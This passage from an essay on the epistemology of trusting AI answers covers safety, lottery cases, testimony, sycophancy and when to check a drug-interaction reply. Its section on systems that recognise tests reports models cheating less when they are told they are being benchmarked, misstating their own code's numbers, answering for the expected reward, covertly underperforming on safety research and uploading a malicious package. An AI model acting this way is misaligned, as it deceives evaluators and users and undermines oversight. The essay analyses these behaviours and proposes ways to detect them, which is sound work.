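The theory has awkward results in law. Police sometimes identify a suspect only by running DNA from a crime scene through a database. An innocent person could match by chance, and the match would need no further explanation, so a court that required normic support could not convict on the match alone, however small that chance was. Some courts have convicted people on little more than this, and Smith accepts that such cases could be a reason to reject the theory. Enoch and colleagues also find the idea of something calling for an explanation mysterious.

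A claim can also have normic support when its probability is low. Many things can distort a witness's memory, and even if each of them would count as something going wrong, it may be quite likely that one of them has happened. Smith therefore suggests that criminal courts might require a high probability as well as normic support.

### Safety

A belief is safe if, formed in the way it was, it could not easily have been false, meaning that it would not be false in situations that differ only slightly from the actual one. (This sense of "safe" is unrelated to AI safety or the safety of medicines.) A losing lottery ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently, so the belief that it lost could easily have been false, however long the odds. Safety differs from sensitivity, which depends on what the person would have believed if the claim had been false, however much would have to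 change for that to happen.

Ochoa (2025), in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, argues that a lack of safety doesn't explain every lottery case. In an imaginary Intergalactic Lottery, each of a vast number of planets spends nearly five thousand years choosing one digit of the winning number, in one case by waiting for fungus to grow into the shape of a numeral. Annie holds a ticket and believes it lost. Her belief is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false, because a different result would have required enormous changes. But she has considered only the odds, and she no more knows that she lost than any other ticket holder would. If Ochoa is right, something other than a lack of safety must explain why Annie doesn't know, though knowledge might still require safety too.

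### Pritchard's argument against trusting generative AI

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, uses safety to argue that a good record is not enough. The paper appeared in the journal *Synthese* in August. Its argument runs:

1. Trusting something involves relying on it to produce a result, and this is appropriate only if the result could not easily fail to happen.
2. A high success rate does not ensure that.
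3. Knowledge requires safety too, so a source that could easily be wrong cannot give knowledge to someone who simply trusts it.
4. Generative AI is usually right but could easily be wrong.
5. Generative AI is therefore untrustworthy as a source of information, and simply trusting it does not give knowledge.

Pritchard supports the second premise with the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He thinks no one should trust it, because it could so easily fail to open. For the third premise, he contrasts lottery odds with a newspaper. Respected newspapers take great care to print the right lottery numbers, so a reader could not easily form a false belief about them.

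Pritchard's evidence for the fourth premise is that generative AI hallucinates. Human experts make mistakes while trying to be accurate, and liars say what they believe to be false. A chatbot that makes up a source and withdraws it as soon as the user objects does not seem to do either. Pritchard takes this as a sign of what the historian Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", a lack of concern for whether an answer is true. On this account, the answers are usually true because the model has learned to imitate experts, but the same imitation can easily produce false ones. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar claim, that a language model sorts continuations of a text by how likely they are, not by whether they are true.

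The conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Pritchard grants that generative AI gives accurate results with a high probability. He leaves open whether future systems could be trustworthy, and says that today's would be trustworthy as instruments if developers removed the faults that make them unsafe. He also allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI, provided they have independent support for what it tells them. The user could know that the two medicines are safe together after checking the answer with a pharmacist. (He argues separately that generative AI is not a candidate for the kind of trust people place in one another.)

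### Whether the parachute shows what it should

The parachute is a weak example because a 1% chance of death is reason enough to refuse it. Most people would also refuse a well-designed parachute that failed on one jump in 100. A fairer test would compare that parachute with one that comes close to failing on every jump but fails only once in a million. Anyone who had to jump should choose the second parachute, even though it could more easily have failed on each jump.

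Pritchard says skydivers carry a reserve parachute to make sure failure could not easily happen, not because the main one has a low success rate. But the lower probability of dying explains why they carry it just as well. If each parachute fails independently once in 100 jumps, both fail on the same jump only once in 10,000.

Enoch and colleagues make a similar point about courts. They ask which of two legal systems readers would choose for their own children. In one, courts convict people only when they know that those people are guilty. In the other, courts have less respectable grounds for their verdicts but convict fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the more accurate system, and they regard choosing the other as a fetish for knowledge. By the same reasoning, a user who can consult only one source should prefer an assistant that is right 99.9% of the time to an adviser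 who is right 97% of the time, even if only the adviser can pass on knowledge. Pritchard may therefore be wrong that appropriate reliance requires safety, even if he is right that knowledge requires it.

### Newspapers, experts and thermometers

Newspapers sometimes print the wrong lottery numbers. Whited, in *Chron readers*, quotes a correction in which the *Houston Chronicle* admitted printing the wrong Mega Millions numbers, and adds that the paper had got lottery numbers wrong before. The Daily Tribune's *Printing error* (2024) describes a Washington man whose ticket matched the numbers published for a $320 million Powerball jackpot in January 2023. Two days later, the local lottery office's website showed different numbers, which matched the televised draw.

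If a newspaper's occasional mistakes show that it could easily be wrong, its readers do not know the lottery results, a conclusion Pritchard would not accept. If a source can make occasional mistakes and still be safe, hallucinations alone do not show that AI systems are unsafe. One would have to show that their errors come about more easily than a newspaper's.

They may well do so. At a careful newspaper, a wrong number reaches readers only if someone makes a mistake and someone else misses it. A chatbot that answers from what it learned in training may have no second check. But this is a difference in procedure, which a developer can change. An assistant could look up the pair in a database that pharmacists use, and a separate program could compare its answer with the entry. The user would still be trusting an AI system, but it would take more than one failure to mislead them.

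Safety is a matter of how firmly an answer depends on the facts, not of whether its source cares about the truth. A thermometer has no concern for truth, but a good one could not easily be wrong. Pritchard himself compares generative AI to a thermometer when he argues that it has no beliefs. A human expert may care a great deal about the truth and still be so confused that any right answer is a fluke.

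Chatbots' readiness to retract their claims is also weak evidence. As the previous section showed, models differ in how easily they retract, and one that does so whenever it is contradicted will retract true answers as well as false ones.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) finds luck elsewhere, in cases where a language model does the right thing but explains it wrongly. It compares these to Gettier cases and uses the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between succeeding through competence and succeeding by luck. But a wrong explanation shows that a success was lucky only if the success depended on the explanation. A pharmacist may correctly remember that two medicines are safe together but give an outdated account of why, and that doesn't make the pharmacist's memory less dependable.

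### Whether errors on other questions count

Suppose the assistant invents birthdays for obscure people. Does this show that it could easily have been wrong about the two medicines? Ochoa distinguishes two versions of safety. The local version requires that the belief in question could not easily have been false. The global version requires the same of every belief that the person might easily have formed in the same way.

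The local version is too lenient for questions about medicines. Whether two drugs interact depends on chemistry, which could not easily have been different. If two drugs do not interact, they do not interact in any situation close to the actual one, so even someone who believed this because of a coin toss would have a safe belief. To exclude the coin toss, the test must also cover the false belief that the person would have formed if the coin had landed the other way.

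The global version does this, but it can be too strict. If believing whatever the assistant says counts as a single way of forming beliefs, one birthday that it might easily have invented makes every belief formed this way unsafe, including the belief that Paris is in France. People do not judge human sources like this. For example, a pharmacist who is bad at remembering birthdays can still tell customers which medicines to avoid.

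The verdict therefore depends on how finely we describe the way the user formed the belief. Pritchard describes the newspaper case narrowly, as believing lottery results in a respected paper, but the AI case broadly, as believing whatever information comes from generative AI. A broader method for the newspaper case, "believing what one reads in print", would also include believing horoscopes and celebrity gossip, and it would not be safe. A fair comparison would use something like "believing this tested assistant about two common medicines", and hallucinated birthdays are weak evidence of how safe that is. This is the generality problem again, and safety theorists need an answer to it as much as reliabilists do, perhaps one like Buijsman's proposal to count only similar cases.

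With a narrow description, some of the methods in the previous section become evidence about safety. If the assistant says "safe" seven times out of ten and "not safe" otherwise, a user who got the right answer could easily have got the wrong one. If it gives the same answer every time, however the user words the question, a true answer depends less on luck. But a model can also repeat a falsehood consistently, so someone who can't check the answer can't tell from its stability whether their belief is true and safe or simply false.

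### How current the evidence is

The research that Pritchard cites on AI errors dates from 2019 to 2025. The oldest of it tested image-recognition programs of the kind Buijsman discusses, which choose a label for a picture, so it is poor evidence of how today's chatbots go wrong. Pritchard, however, uses it to argue that generative AI does not really see images, because a change too small for people to notice can make the AI describe a picture wrongly.

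The evidence about invented facts is less out of date, since even the leading model on AA-Omniscience still gets about 12% of the questions wrong. But those questions are difficult, so the figure doesn't show how easily a model could be wrong about common medicines. The two Gemini 4 models with a hallucination rate of only 4% are also hard to reconcile with the claim that generative AI is indifferent to whether its answers are true, at least if indifference should show in its behaviour.

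Pritchard's fourth premise is therefore plausible for obscure questions, especially when a model that seldom abstains answers them from memory, but much less plausible for well-documented facts. His argument doesn't show where the premise stops being plausible, because it relies only on the fact that hallucinations happen, not on how often they happen or on which questions.

### The Lockean thesis and conjunctions

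Another response is to ask what it is rational to believe rather than what one can know. According to the Lockean thesis, it is rational to believe a claim if and only if its probability, given one's evidence, is above some threshold. In *Justification, Normalcy and Evidential Probability*, Smith questions a closely related view of justification, but he considers it widespread and explains its appeal. Hardly anyone can rule out every possibility of error, so it seems natural to ask only that the risk be small.

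If the threshold for belief is 95%, the user may believe the assistant's answer when it is 99% likely to be correct. Someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of a million may also believe that the ticket lost. A Lockean can accept both conclusions and add that neither person has knowledge.

The trouble starts when people combine beliefs. Suppose the assistant writes a report containing 100 independent claims, each with a 99% probability of being true. The probability that all of them are true is:

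0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

So a Lockean reader should believe each claim but not that the report is free of errors, since it probably contains at least one. With a threshold of 95%, the reader can believe that five of the claims are all true (0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1%) but not six (0.99⁶ ≈ 94.1%). This violates the attractive rule that someone who rationally believes two things may also believe that both are true.

The result depends on how the errors are related:

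| Relation between the errors in 100 claims, each 99% probable | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|
| Exactly one claim is false, as with "this ticket will lose" in a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner | 0% |
| The errors are independent | 37% |
| The claims are all true together or all false together | 99% |

In the lottery, the Lockean may believe of each ticket that it will lose while being certain that one will win. These beliefs cannot all be true.

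Lockeans usually give up the rule about combining beliefs. They can point out that a careful author believes every sentence in her book and still expects to find a mistake somewhere. The same seems true of the assistant's report, but giving up the rule is harder to accept when someone needs the combined claim. A patient who takes ten medicines has 45 pairs to worry about. If the assistant says that each pair is safe, and each answer is 99% likely to be right with independent errors, the probability that no two of the medicines interact is about 64%. The patient may believe each of the 45 answers but not the conclusion she needs, that all the pairs are safe. For that conclusion to be 99% probable, each answer would have to be about 99.98% likely to be right.

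Normic support does not have this problem. If each of the 45 answers could be false only because something had gone wrong, the same is true of all 45 together. But a theory that required only normic support would allow the patient to believe that none of the medicines interact, despite a 36% chance of being wrong. For someone about to swallow them, that is worse than having beliefs that conflict with the rule. Requiring a high probability as well would prevent this but bring back the conflict. Whichever theory is right, the patient needs the probability for the whole combination, which is much lower than the assistant's success rate on single pairs suggests.

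## Whether an informant needs more than a good record

If a pharmacist tells a patient that ten medicines are safe together and is wrong, the pharmacist owes the patient an explanation. Several philosophers think this responsibility is part of what entitles people to believe what others tell them. If they are right, an AI system may lack part of what would entitle people to believe it, however well it scores on tests.

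### The assurance view

According to the assurance view, a speaker gives a listener a reason to believe a claim by taking responsibility for its truth. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that this reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence. In an example from Graham's review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, someone who watches a friend go to the fridge for another beer has evidence that there is beer inside, but the friend has taken no responsibility for that belief. If the friend says "there's beer in the fridge," the friend takes responsibility, and the listener is entitled to complain if there is none.

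*Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman, 2005) describes telling someone something as inviting them to trust the speaker. Suppose a woman tells a man that it is noon and he gives her word no weight. She may fairly feel slighted, unless he doubts only her watch, perhaps because he saw her bang it. She would have no such complaint if a stranger overheard her and did the same. If the man accepts her invitation and someone challenges his belief, he can hold her responsible for giving a reason, and if she has none, she has misled him.

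Moran also argues that speech would be poor evidence if it were only evidence. A detective who learns that somebody left a footprint on purpose, to make him believe something, stops relying on it. People always speak on purpose, so something other than the value of their speech as evidence must explain why we believe them. Graham replies that deliberate evidence can be good if the person who produced it meant to help. Hikers pile up stones to influence what other hikers believe about the path, and this doesn't make the stones a worse guide.

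The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn secretly listens. Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do, but the friend has assured only you. Your belief seems no better justified than hers.

Moran can answer that Evelyn gets the same reason as you, even though only you may complain. Graham compares this to a speed limit, which only the police can enforce but which every driver can expect others to roughly obey. In the same way, anyone who knows that a speaker will have to answer for a claim can expect the speaker to have good grounds for it.

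This answer makes the view more plausible, but it also turns responsibility into a sign of reliability. People who will have to answer for their claims tend to check them first, and we can measure how well this works. A pharmacist who accepts full responsibility and is right 90% of the time is a worse guide to the truth than an anonymous leaflet that is right 99% of the time. A patient harmed by the pharmacist's advice has someone to complain to, but that does not make the advice more likely to have been true.

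### The testimony gap

Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady think that responsibility matters more than this. The argument of Sparrow and Flenady for a "testimony gap" runs:

1. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does. Holding someone responsible makes sense only if they could feel remorse and suffer punishment, and we could never tell whether a machine did either.
2. Asserting something is an action for which the speaker is responsible. According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, a speaker takes on a commitment to defend the claim with reasons and to act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but has no thought of leaving, does not really mean it.
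3. Machines therefore cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe it unless a person vouches for the machine.
5. The person who vouches often cannot check or predict the outputs, so it may be unjust to hold that person responsible for them.

The reason given in the first step is controversial because it ties responsibility to having a face and body that can express feelings. Sparrow and Flenady say their argument needs only that step's conclusion that machines are not full moral agents, which most writers on the subject accept.

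The fourth step goes too far, as one of Brandom's own examples suggests. A trainer teaches a parrot to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot does not understand the words, since it cannot work out that a red thing is coloured and is not green. But Brandom accepts that a listener may infer that something red is nearby, because the squawks reliably accompany red things. The listener then has a reason for belief, even though the parrot did not offer one. Sparrow and Flenady similarly accept that people may observe a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track the facts and form beliefs on that basis, as long as they take responsibility for doing so.

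The gap therefore concerns who must answer for a mistake. The user can still treat the assistant as Brandom treats the parrot and infer from its record that the two medicines are safe. But suppose the user passes the advice on to a relative, who asks how the user knows. Sparrow and Flenady regard "the machine said so" as an excuse, not a justification. To justify the claim, the user would have to give reasons for thinking the machine reliable, which test results are supposed to provide.

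### Whether developers can answer for the outputs

Sparrow and Flenady accept that a suitable person can vouch for a machine. That person usually needs some way to check that the machine is working properly, and needs standing among their peers, perhaps through a professional association or a history of sound judgement. The person doesn't always have to explain how the machine works. A community that accepts their word can later change its mind, much as courts can depart from earlier decisions.

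A developer is an obvious candidate to take responsibility for what its AI system says, since it can publish test results, correct errors and compensate people whom its product harms. Holding the developer responsible also seems fairer than blaming a doctor whose hospital requires them to use the system, because the developer chose to sell it. The law often makes manufacturers pay for the harm their defective products cause, even when they were not careless.

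But a developer cannot vouch for a chatbot's answer as a pharmacist vouches for advice, because nobody at the company has read the answer about the two medicines. At most, the company can vouch for a rate of accuracy, such as 95% on questions of a certain kind, and it weakens that assurance if it also tells users to check anything important. A forum essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, says that people who assert something in public should stake some reputation on it, so that others can track how reliable they are. A developer can stake its reputation on a named version of its assistant. It then has a motive to keep that version accurate, and users have some reason to expect the record to continue.

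### Whether the source must believe what it says

Pritchard has a second argument against trusting generative AI, separate from his claim that it could too easily be wrong. Trusting a person involves more than relying on them. A client can rely on a slapdash tax adviser without trusting him if the adviser's boss audits all his work. When people we trust let us down, we feel betrayed, whereas a faulty device only disappoints us. Pritchard proposes, as a minimal condition for trusting an informant as a person, that the informant believes what they tell us.

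Pritchard thinks generative AI cannot meet this condition because it imitates human reasoning without understanding the language it produces, so it neither believes nor disbelieves anything. When people trust it as they would a person, he attributes their mistake to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute thought to software because its output seems human. He acknowledges that some researchers disagree about whether these systems understand anything.

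Lackey's most famous example suggests that a listener can learn something from a speaker who does not believe it. Stella is a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks, keeps her religion out of the classroom and correctly tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The pupils seem to learn this from her, although she does not believe it and therefore does not know it. Lackey concludes that learning from a speaker depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable, not on what the speaker believes.

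Pritchard uses the same teacher to support his own condition. He thinks her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out that she had never believed what she taught them, but he grants that they can and should rely on what she tells them. Someone who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together is in the pupils' position, and needs reliable statements more than a relationship that the source could betray. Pritchard's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat a chatbot as a friend, but not a separate reason to disbelieve what it says.

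Some philosophers object that Stella only passes on what the textbook's authors knew, so someone in the chain still has the knowledge. That may be true of a chatbot that repeats a leaflet, but it is less clear when the chatbot combines several sources into a claim nobody has made before. Elizabeth Fricker holds that testimony gives knowledge because the speaker knows, not merely because the speaker is reliable. Lackey disputes this in *Reliability and knowledge in the epistemology of testimony*.

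Zimmerman (2008), reviewing Lackey's *Learning from Words*, accepts that Stella's pupils can learn from her, but objects that liars, flatterers and schemers vastly outnumber people who conscientiously teach what they do not believe. Listeners are therefore sensible to reject statements that do not reflect the speaker's own views. A person's sincerity is useful evidence that what they say depends on the facts and not on what they hope to gain. If an AI system has no beliefs to be sincere about, its users need other evidence that what it says depends on the facts.

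### Accounts of machine testimony

Other philosophers think that machines can testify. Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, argues that testifiers, unlike instruments, can deceive, and that some robots can testify because people can design them to deceive. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also appeals to deception, and rejects the intermediate category of "quasi-testimony". Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, had used that category to allow that devices can testify under some conditions while still differing from people. *AI assertion* requires that a system's outputs have the function of describing things and that the people who deal with the system be able to sanction it. A language model that has completed only its first stage of training does not meet the first requirement.

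In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Gerol Petruzella starts from the fact that people treat chatbots much as they treat human informants. Petruzella argues that people who do this have already taken on the commitments that go with testimony, and cannot consistently drop them only for a chatbot's claims about its own inner states. Wheeler, according to Ganapini's (2021) summary of his paper, similarly suggests that robots may in practice become testifiers if people come to see them as honest or deceitful.

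How people treat a source does not show that it deserves the treatment, since the ELIZA effect would produce the same behaviour. Petruzella replies that people must then either treat chatbots as testifiers throughout or admit that they are pretending. But a third option is to question a chatbot because this often produces better answers, and still judge each answer by the evidence that it is reliable.

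Calling an AI's answers "testimony" does very little to help the user with two medicines decide whether to believe them. Wheeler's criterion matters more because a source that can deceive may give answers that depend on who is asking and why. That threatens the inference from its record, whatever we call its answers.

### Answers shaped to please

Unlike a thermometer's reading, a chatbot's answer may depend partly on the user's opinion, because of how developers train it. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, describes a common method in which people choose the better of two answers, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that this program scores highly. The method rewards what people prefer, and people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. Šekrst cites Sharma and colleagues for the finding that models are sycophantic,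 meaning they tend to tell users what they want to hear.

Some models have this tendency more strongly than others, as their different reactions to being contradicted showed. Developers now test for it. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the tests covered false premises and pressure to give in, and that the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty.

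Even a moderate tendency to agree can do harm that an accuracy figure would hide. Take the earlier assistant that judges 95% of harmful pairs and 95% of harmless pairs correctly, when 2% of all pairs interact. Now suppose that users add "I assume they're safe", and that the assistant simply agrees with 30% of them and answers the rest as before. For 10,000 pairs, the results would be:

| | Neutral question | "I assume they're safe" |
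|---|---|---|
| Interactions missed, out of 200 | 10 | 67 |
| Harmless pairs wrongly flagged, out of 9,800 | 490 | 343 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 95.9% |
| Share of reassurances that are right | 99.9% | 99.3% |

The assistant misses nearly seven times as many interactions, but its accuracy goes up because most pairs are safe and agreeing with the user is usually right. For the same reason, the share of its reassurances that are right hardly changes.

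Agreeing with users makes the assistant's reassurances weaker evidence of safety. After a neutral question, the assistant is 19 times as likely to say "safe" about a harmless pair as about a harmful one (95% against 5%). After the user's remark, it is only about 2.9 times as likely (96.5% against 33.5%). Warnings remain as reliable as before, with about 28% right in both columns, because agreeing with users removes the same proportion of true and false warnings.

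On Šekrst's account of testimony, a report is evidence about the weather only if the weather is one of the reasons the speaker made it. Similarly, the answer "safe" is evidence about the user's assumption to the extent that the assumption produced it.

### Systems that recognise tests

A system may also behave differently because it has detected a test. For example, in 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and reduce their emissions during them. The laboratory results could not show what the cars emitted on the road, however many tests they passed.

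The newest language models show signs of something similar, although it can arise without anyone deliberately programming it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment using a task that offers an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. On some other tasks, Fable 5.2 gave a false account of the numbers in its own code, which made it look at first as though the program marking the work was at fault. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

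Anthropic has looked for the same thing inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an investigator reviews transcripts of behavioural audits using tools that read a model's internal activity, and another model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means recognising a test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how, or how much, the behaviour changed. A model that became more careful in tests would look better than it is, while one that became suspicious and unhelpful would look worse.

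Models can also mistake real use for a test. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. According to Anthropic, the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

Training rewards can have a related effect on answers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an episode, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos 5.2 gave the answer it expected to be rewarded instead of the one it believed was right. If a system did this regularly, its score would measure how well it predicts the answer key. This would matter most where the key is wrong. A score can also understate what a system can do. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research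 tasks.

### What happens to the inference

Every calculation from the assistant's score has assumed that the assistant treats test questions and real ones alike. If it recognises some of the test questions as a test, the score mixes two rates:

score = q × t + (1 − q) × u

Here q is the share of test questions that it recognises, t is its accuracy on those, and u is its accuracy on the rest. Since t cannot exceed 100%, u must be at least (score − q)/(1 − q). If the assistant treats real questions like the test questions it does not recognise, and they are equally difficult, this is also the lowest accuracy in use that a score of 95% allows:

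| Test questions recognised | Lowest accuracy in use |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% or more | 0% |

Adding questions would not help, because it would only measure the same mixture more precisely. The 3/n rule fails for the same reason. After 30,000 clean answers to questions the assistant recognised, a tester could say only that it rarely makes deadly errors in tests.

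These are worst cases, and the gap is probably much smaller for simple factual questions. Recognising a test cannot give a model knowledge it lacks, but it could make the model search more thoroughly, check its work or decline to guess. The gap should therefore be larger on long tasks where effort and honesty affect the result. The evidence so far comes mainly from such tasks. The experiment with Fable 5.2 measured cheating on a programming task, and Anthropic's audits looked at behaviour. Neither shows that a model gives worse answers about medicines when it thinks a real person is asking.

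This helps explain why a human adviser's beliefs and responsibilities seem to matter. A pharmacist who believes what she says and will be held responsible for it has the same reasons to be accurate at the counter as in an examination. Those reasons support the inference from her past record to the reliability of her next answer. With an AI system, testers have to support that inference directly.

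### Evidence that would restore it

To check whether a system shapes its answers to please the user, testers can ask each question in three forms: one neutral, one in which the user assumes the medicines are safe, and one in which the user assumes they are dangerous. If the answers rarely change, the user's opinion has little effect on them. The testers should report missed drug interactions separately for each form, because overall accuracy can rise even when the system misses more interactions.

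To check for test recognition, evaluators can vary the signs of a test and see whether the answers change, as peralice did. Behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model detects a test has what cheema calls evaluation invariance. A weakness of this method is that the model may still recognise the test without the line about a benchmark. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a more direct approach, in which Anthropic suppresses the internal signs that a model has recognised a test and checks whether its behaviour changes.

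Asking the assistant whether it behaves differently in tests would show little. Petruzella describes a "credibility trap" in which AI systems' reports about their inner states, if shaped by training, may reflect the training rather than the states. Šekrst found evidence of this in small open models. Their denials of being conscious came largely from a small set of example dialogues that developers had selected, and the denials changed with the framing. The strongest influence was the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak. Without it, the models largely went back to describing themselves as they had before that training. A tester who sends a model questions without the formatting used in chatbots may therefore measure different behaviour from what users see.

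The best evidence comes from real use. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cars by measuring their emissions on the road, and the pharmacy chain could similarly check a random sample of answers that the assistant had already given to customers. There would have been no test for the assistant to detect when it gave those answers. If it scored 95% on the 1,000 test questions and 94% on 1,000 equally difficult real ones, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in accuracy would run from about −1 to 3 percentage points. That would rule out a large drop, but not a change in the rate of very rare errors.

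Developers could also try to remove the motive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system whose predictions would not depend on their consequences. Users would still need evidence that a particular system had this property, and new evidence for each new version. The line about a benchmark made little difference to Claude Fable 5.1, but a tester who expected the same of its successor would have been wrong.

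## Deciding when to believe and when to check

Whether the user with the two medicines should ring a pharmacist depends on how likely the AI system's answer is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much effort a check takes. The user can weigh these without first settling whether a well-supported answer counts as knowledge.

### The checking rule

Call the probability of error p, the loss from an error L and the cost of a check c. Assume for now that a check would reveal any error in time to prevent the harm. Someone who acts on the answer without checking loses L with probability p, so their expected loss is p × L. Someone who checks pays c and avoids the loss. Checking is therefore worthwhile when:

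p × L > c

By the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, 10 of the assistant's 9,320 reassurances are wrong, or about 0.1%. Suppose the user values the harm from an interaction at $50,000, counting hospital bills, lost earnings and suffering, and a pharmacist's check costs $20 in fees and time. The expected loss without a check is:

(10 / 9,320) × $50,000 ≈ $54

That is more than $20, so the user should ring the pharmacist. Checking and not checking would cost the same if the error rate were c/L, which is 20/50,000, or one in 2,500. Acting on the assistant's reassurances unchecked would make sense only if they were right more than 99.96% of the time.

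The checking rule gives a threshold for acting without a check, 1 − c/L, which rises with the stakes, as Schmidt and Blatt think a reliability threshold should. It is not a threshold for belief, because the user can believe that the medicines are safe together and still ring to check, just as people who expect their house not to burn down buy insurance.

The same rule applies to warnings. About 72% of the assistant's warnings are false, but a false warning usually does less harm, because the user only goes without a useful medicine. If that costs the user $100, the expected loss from believing the warning is $72, so a $20 check is again worthwhile.

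Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches a share s of them, it is worthwhile when s × p × L > c. Checking the reassurance with the pharmacist justifies the $20 if the pharmacist would catch more than about 37% of the assistant's errors. A second chatbot costs almost nothing to consult, but it may repeat the first one's mistake. If it caught 20% of the errors, the expected loss would fall from $54 to about $43, and the user should still ring the pharmacist.

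### How the answer changes with the stakes

With the error rate and the cost of the check fixed, the decision depends on the harm:

| Loss if "safe together" is wrong | Expected loss without a check | Worth a $20 check? |
|---|---|---|
| $500 (a drowsy afternoon) | $0.54 | No |
| $5,000 (a night in hospital) | $5.40 | No |
| $50,000 (a serious injury) | $54 | Yes |
| $1,000,000 (a permanent disability) | $1,073 | Yes |

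The break-even loss is about $18,600. A user who does not know which of these harms an interaction would cause should average over them, and even a small chance of the worst one can account for most of the average. A 5% chance of the million-dollar harm is enough by itself to justify the check.

A change in the error rate can matter just as much. If the user had added "I assume they're safe" and the assistant tended to agree with users, as in the earlier example, about 0.7% of its reassurances would be wrong, and the expected loss would be about $350.

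If each missed interaction would do a separate $50,000 of harm, the expected loss for the patient with ten medicines and 45 pairs is 45 times as high, or about $2,400. One conversation with a pharmacist could cover the whole list. Expected losses add up whether or not the assistant's errors are independent, so the patient can calculate this total without knowing how the errors are related. She would need to know that to calculate the probability that all 45 answers are right.

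### When the error rate is uncertain

The right error rate for a single decision is the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely each one is. This average can be much higher than the most likely rate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the error rate is 0.02%, and a 10% chance that a recent update has raised it to 1%. The most likely rate gives an expected loss of $10, which would not justify a check. But the average rate is 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.118%, which gives an expected loss of $59.

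Sampling error matters less here. If the 9,320 reassurances came from a real test, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 0.06% to 0.20%, and the expected loss from $29 to $99. The user should ring at either end of that range. The share of pairs that interact, which the calculation assumed to be 2%, is more uncertain. If only 0.5% of pairs like the user's interact, the expected loss is about $13 and the check is not worth $20. The break-even share, at which checking is just worth $20, is about 0.75%.

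An organisation that approves a system for many people may reasonably be stricter, because it can postpone the decision and test more. In Zhao's billing chatbot example, the company's limit is a failure rate of 2.5%. It would not accept a chatbot with an estimated rate of 1.8% if the 95% upper bound were 2.9%, although Zhao points out that such a result does not show the true rate is above the limit. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give roughly these figures. If the chatbot kept failing at the same rate, the company would need about 1,400 conversations in total to bring the upper bound below 2.5%. Under such a rule, the developer has to show that the failure rate is below the limit, and so has a reason to test thoroughly.

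### Outputs that people can check directly

Some outputs are much cheaper to check than to produce. When a check is cheap and dependable enough, the system's record hardly matters.

When an assistant cites a source, the user can look it up, but has to confirm that it exists, supports the claim and is up to date. The lawyers whom a court fined for citing invented cases could have discovered the problem by checking that the cases existed. A user who finds the answer in an official leaflet relies on the leaflet's publisher, whose testimony they probably have better reason to accept. But a leaflet can confirm "they interact" more easily than "safe together". One sentence can establish an interaction, whereas a leaflet that mentions no interaction is good evidence of safety only if someone looked for that interaction and the leaflet would have listed it.

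Users can check code by running it. If an assistant writes a program to add up a year's expenses, the user can try it on a month they have already added up by hand. But such tests cover only the cases someone thought to try, so a program can pass them and still be wrong. The incomplete tests in SWE-bench Pro, for example, accepted partial fixes.

Mathematical proofs allow the most complete check. Lean is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A proof that passes is equally good however often the system that wrote it fails. The reader still has to trust the kernel, and should have Lean list the proof's assumptions, because an author can add an assumption or leave a gap that Lean will provisionally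 accept.

In November 2026, an AI research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, as The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it. Because the proof itself was checked, people could believe it without first estimating how often the system's proofs are correct.

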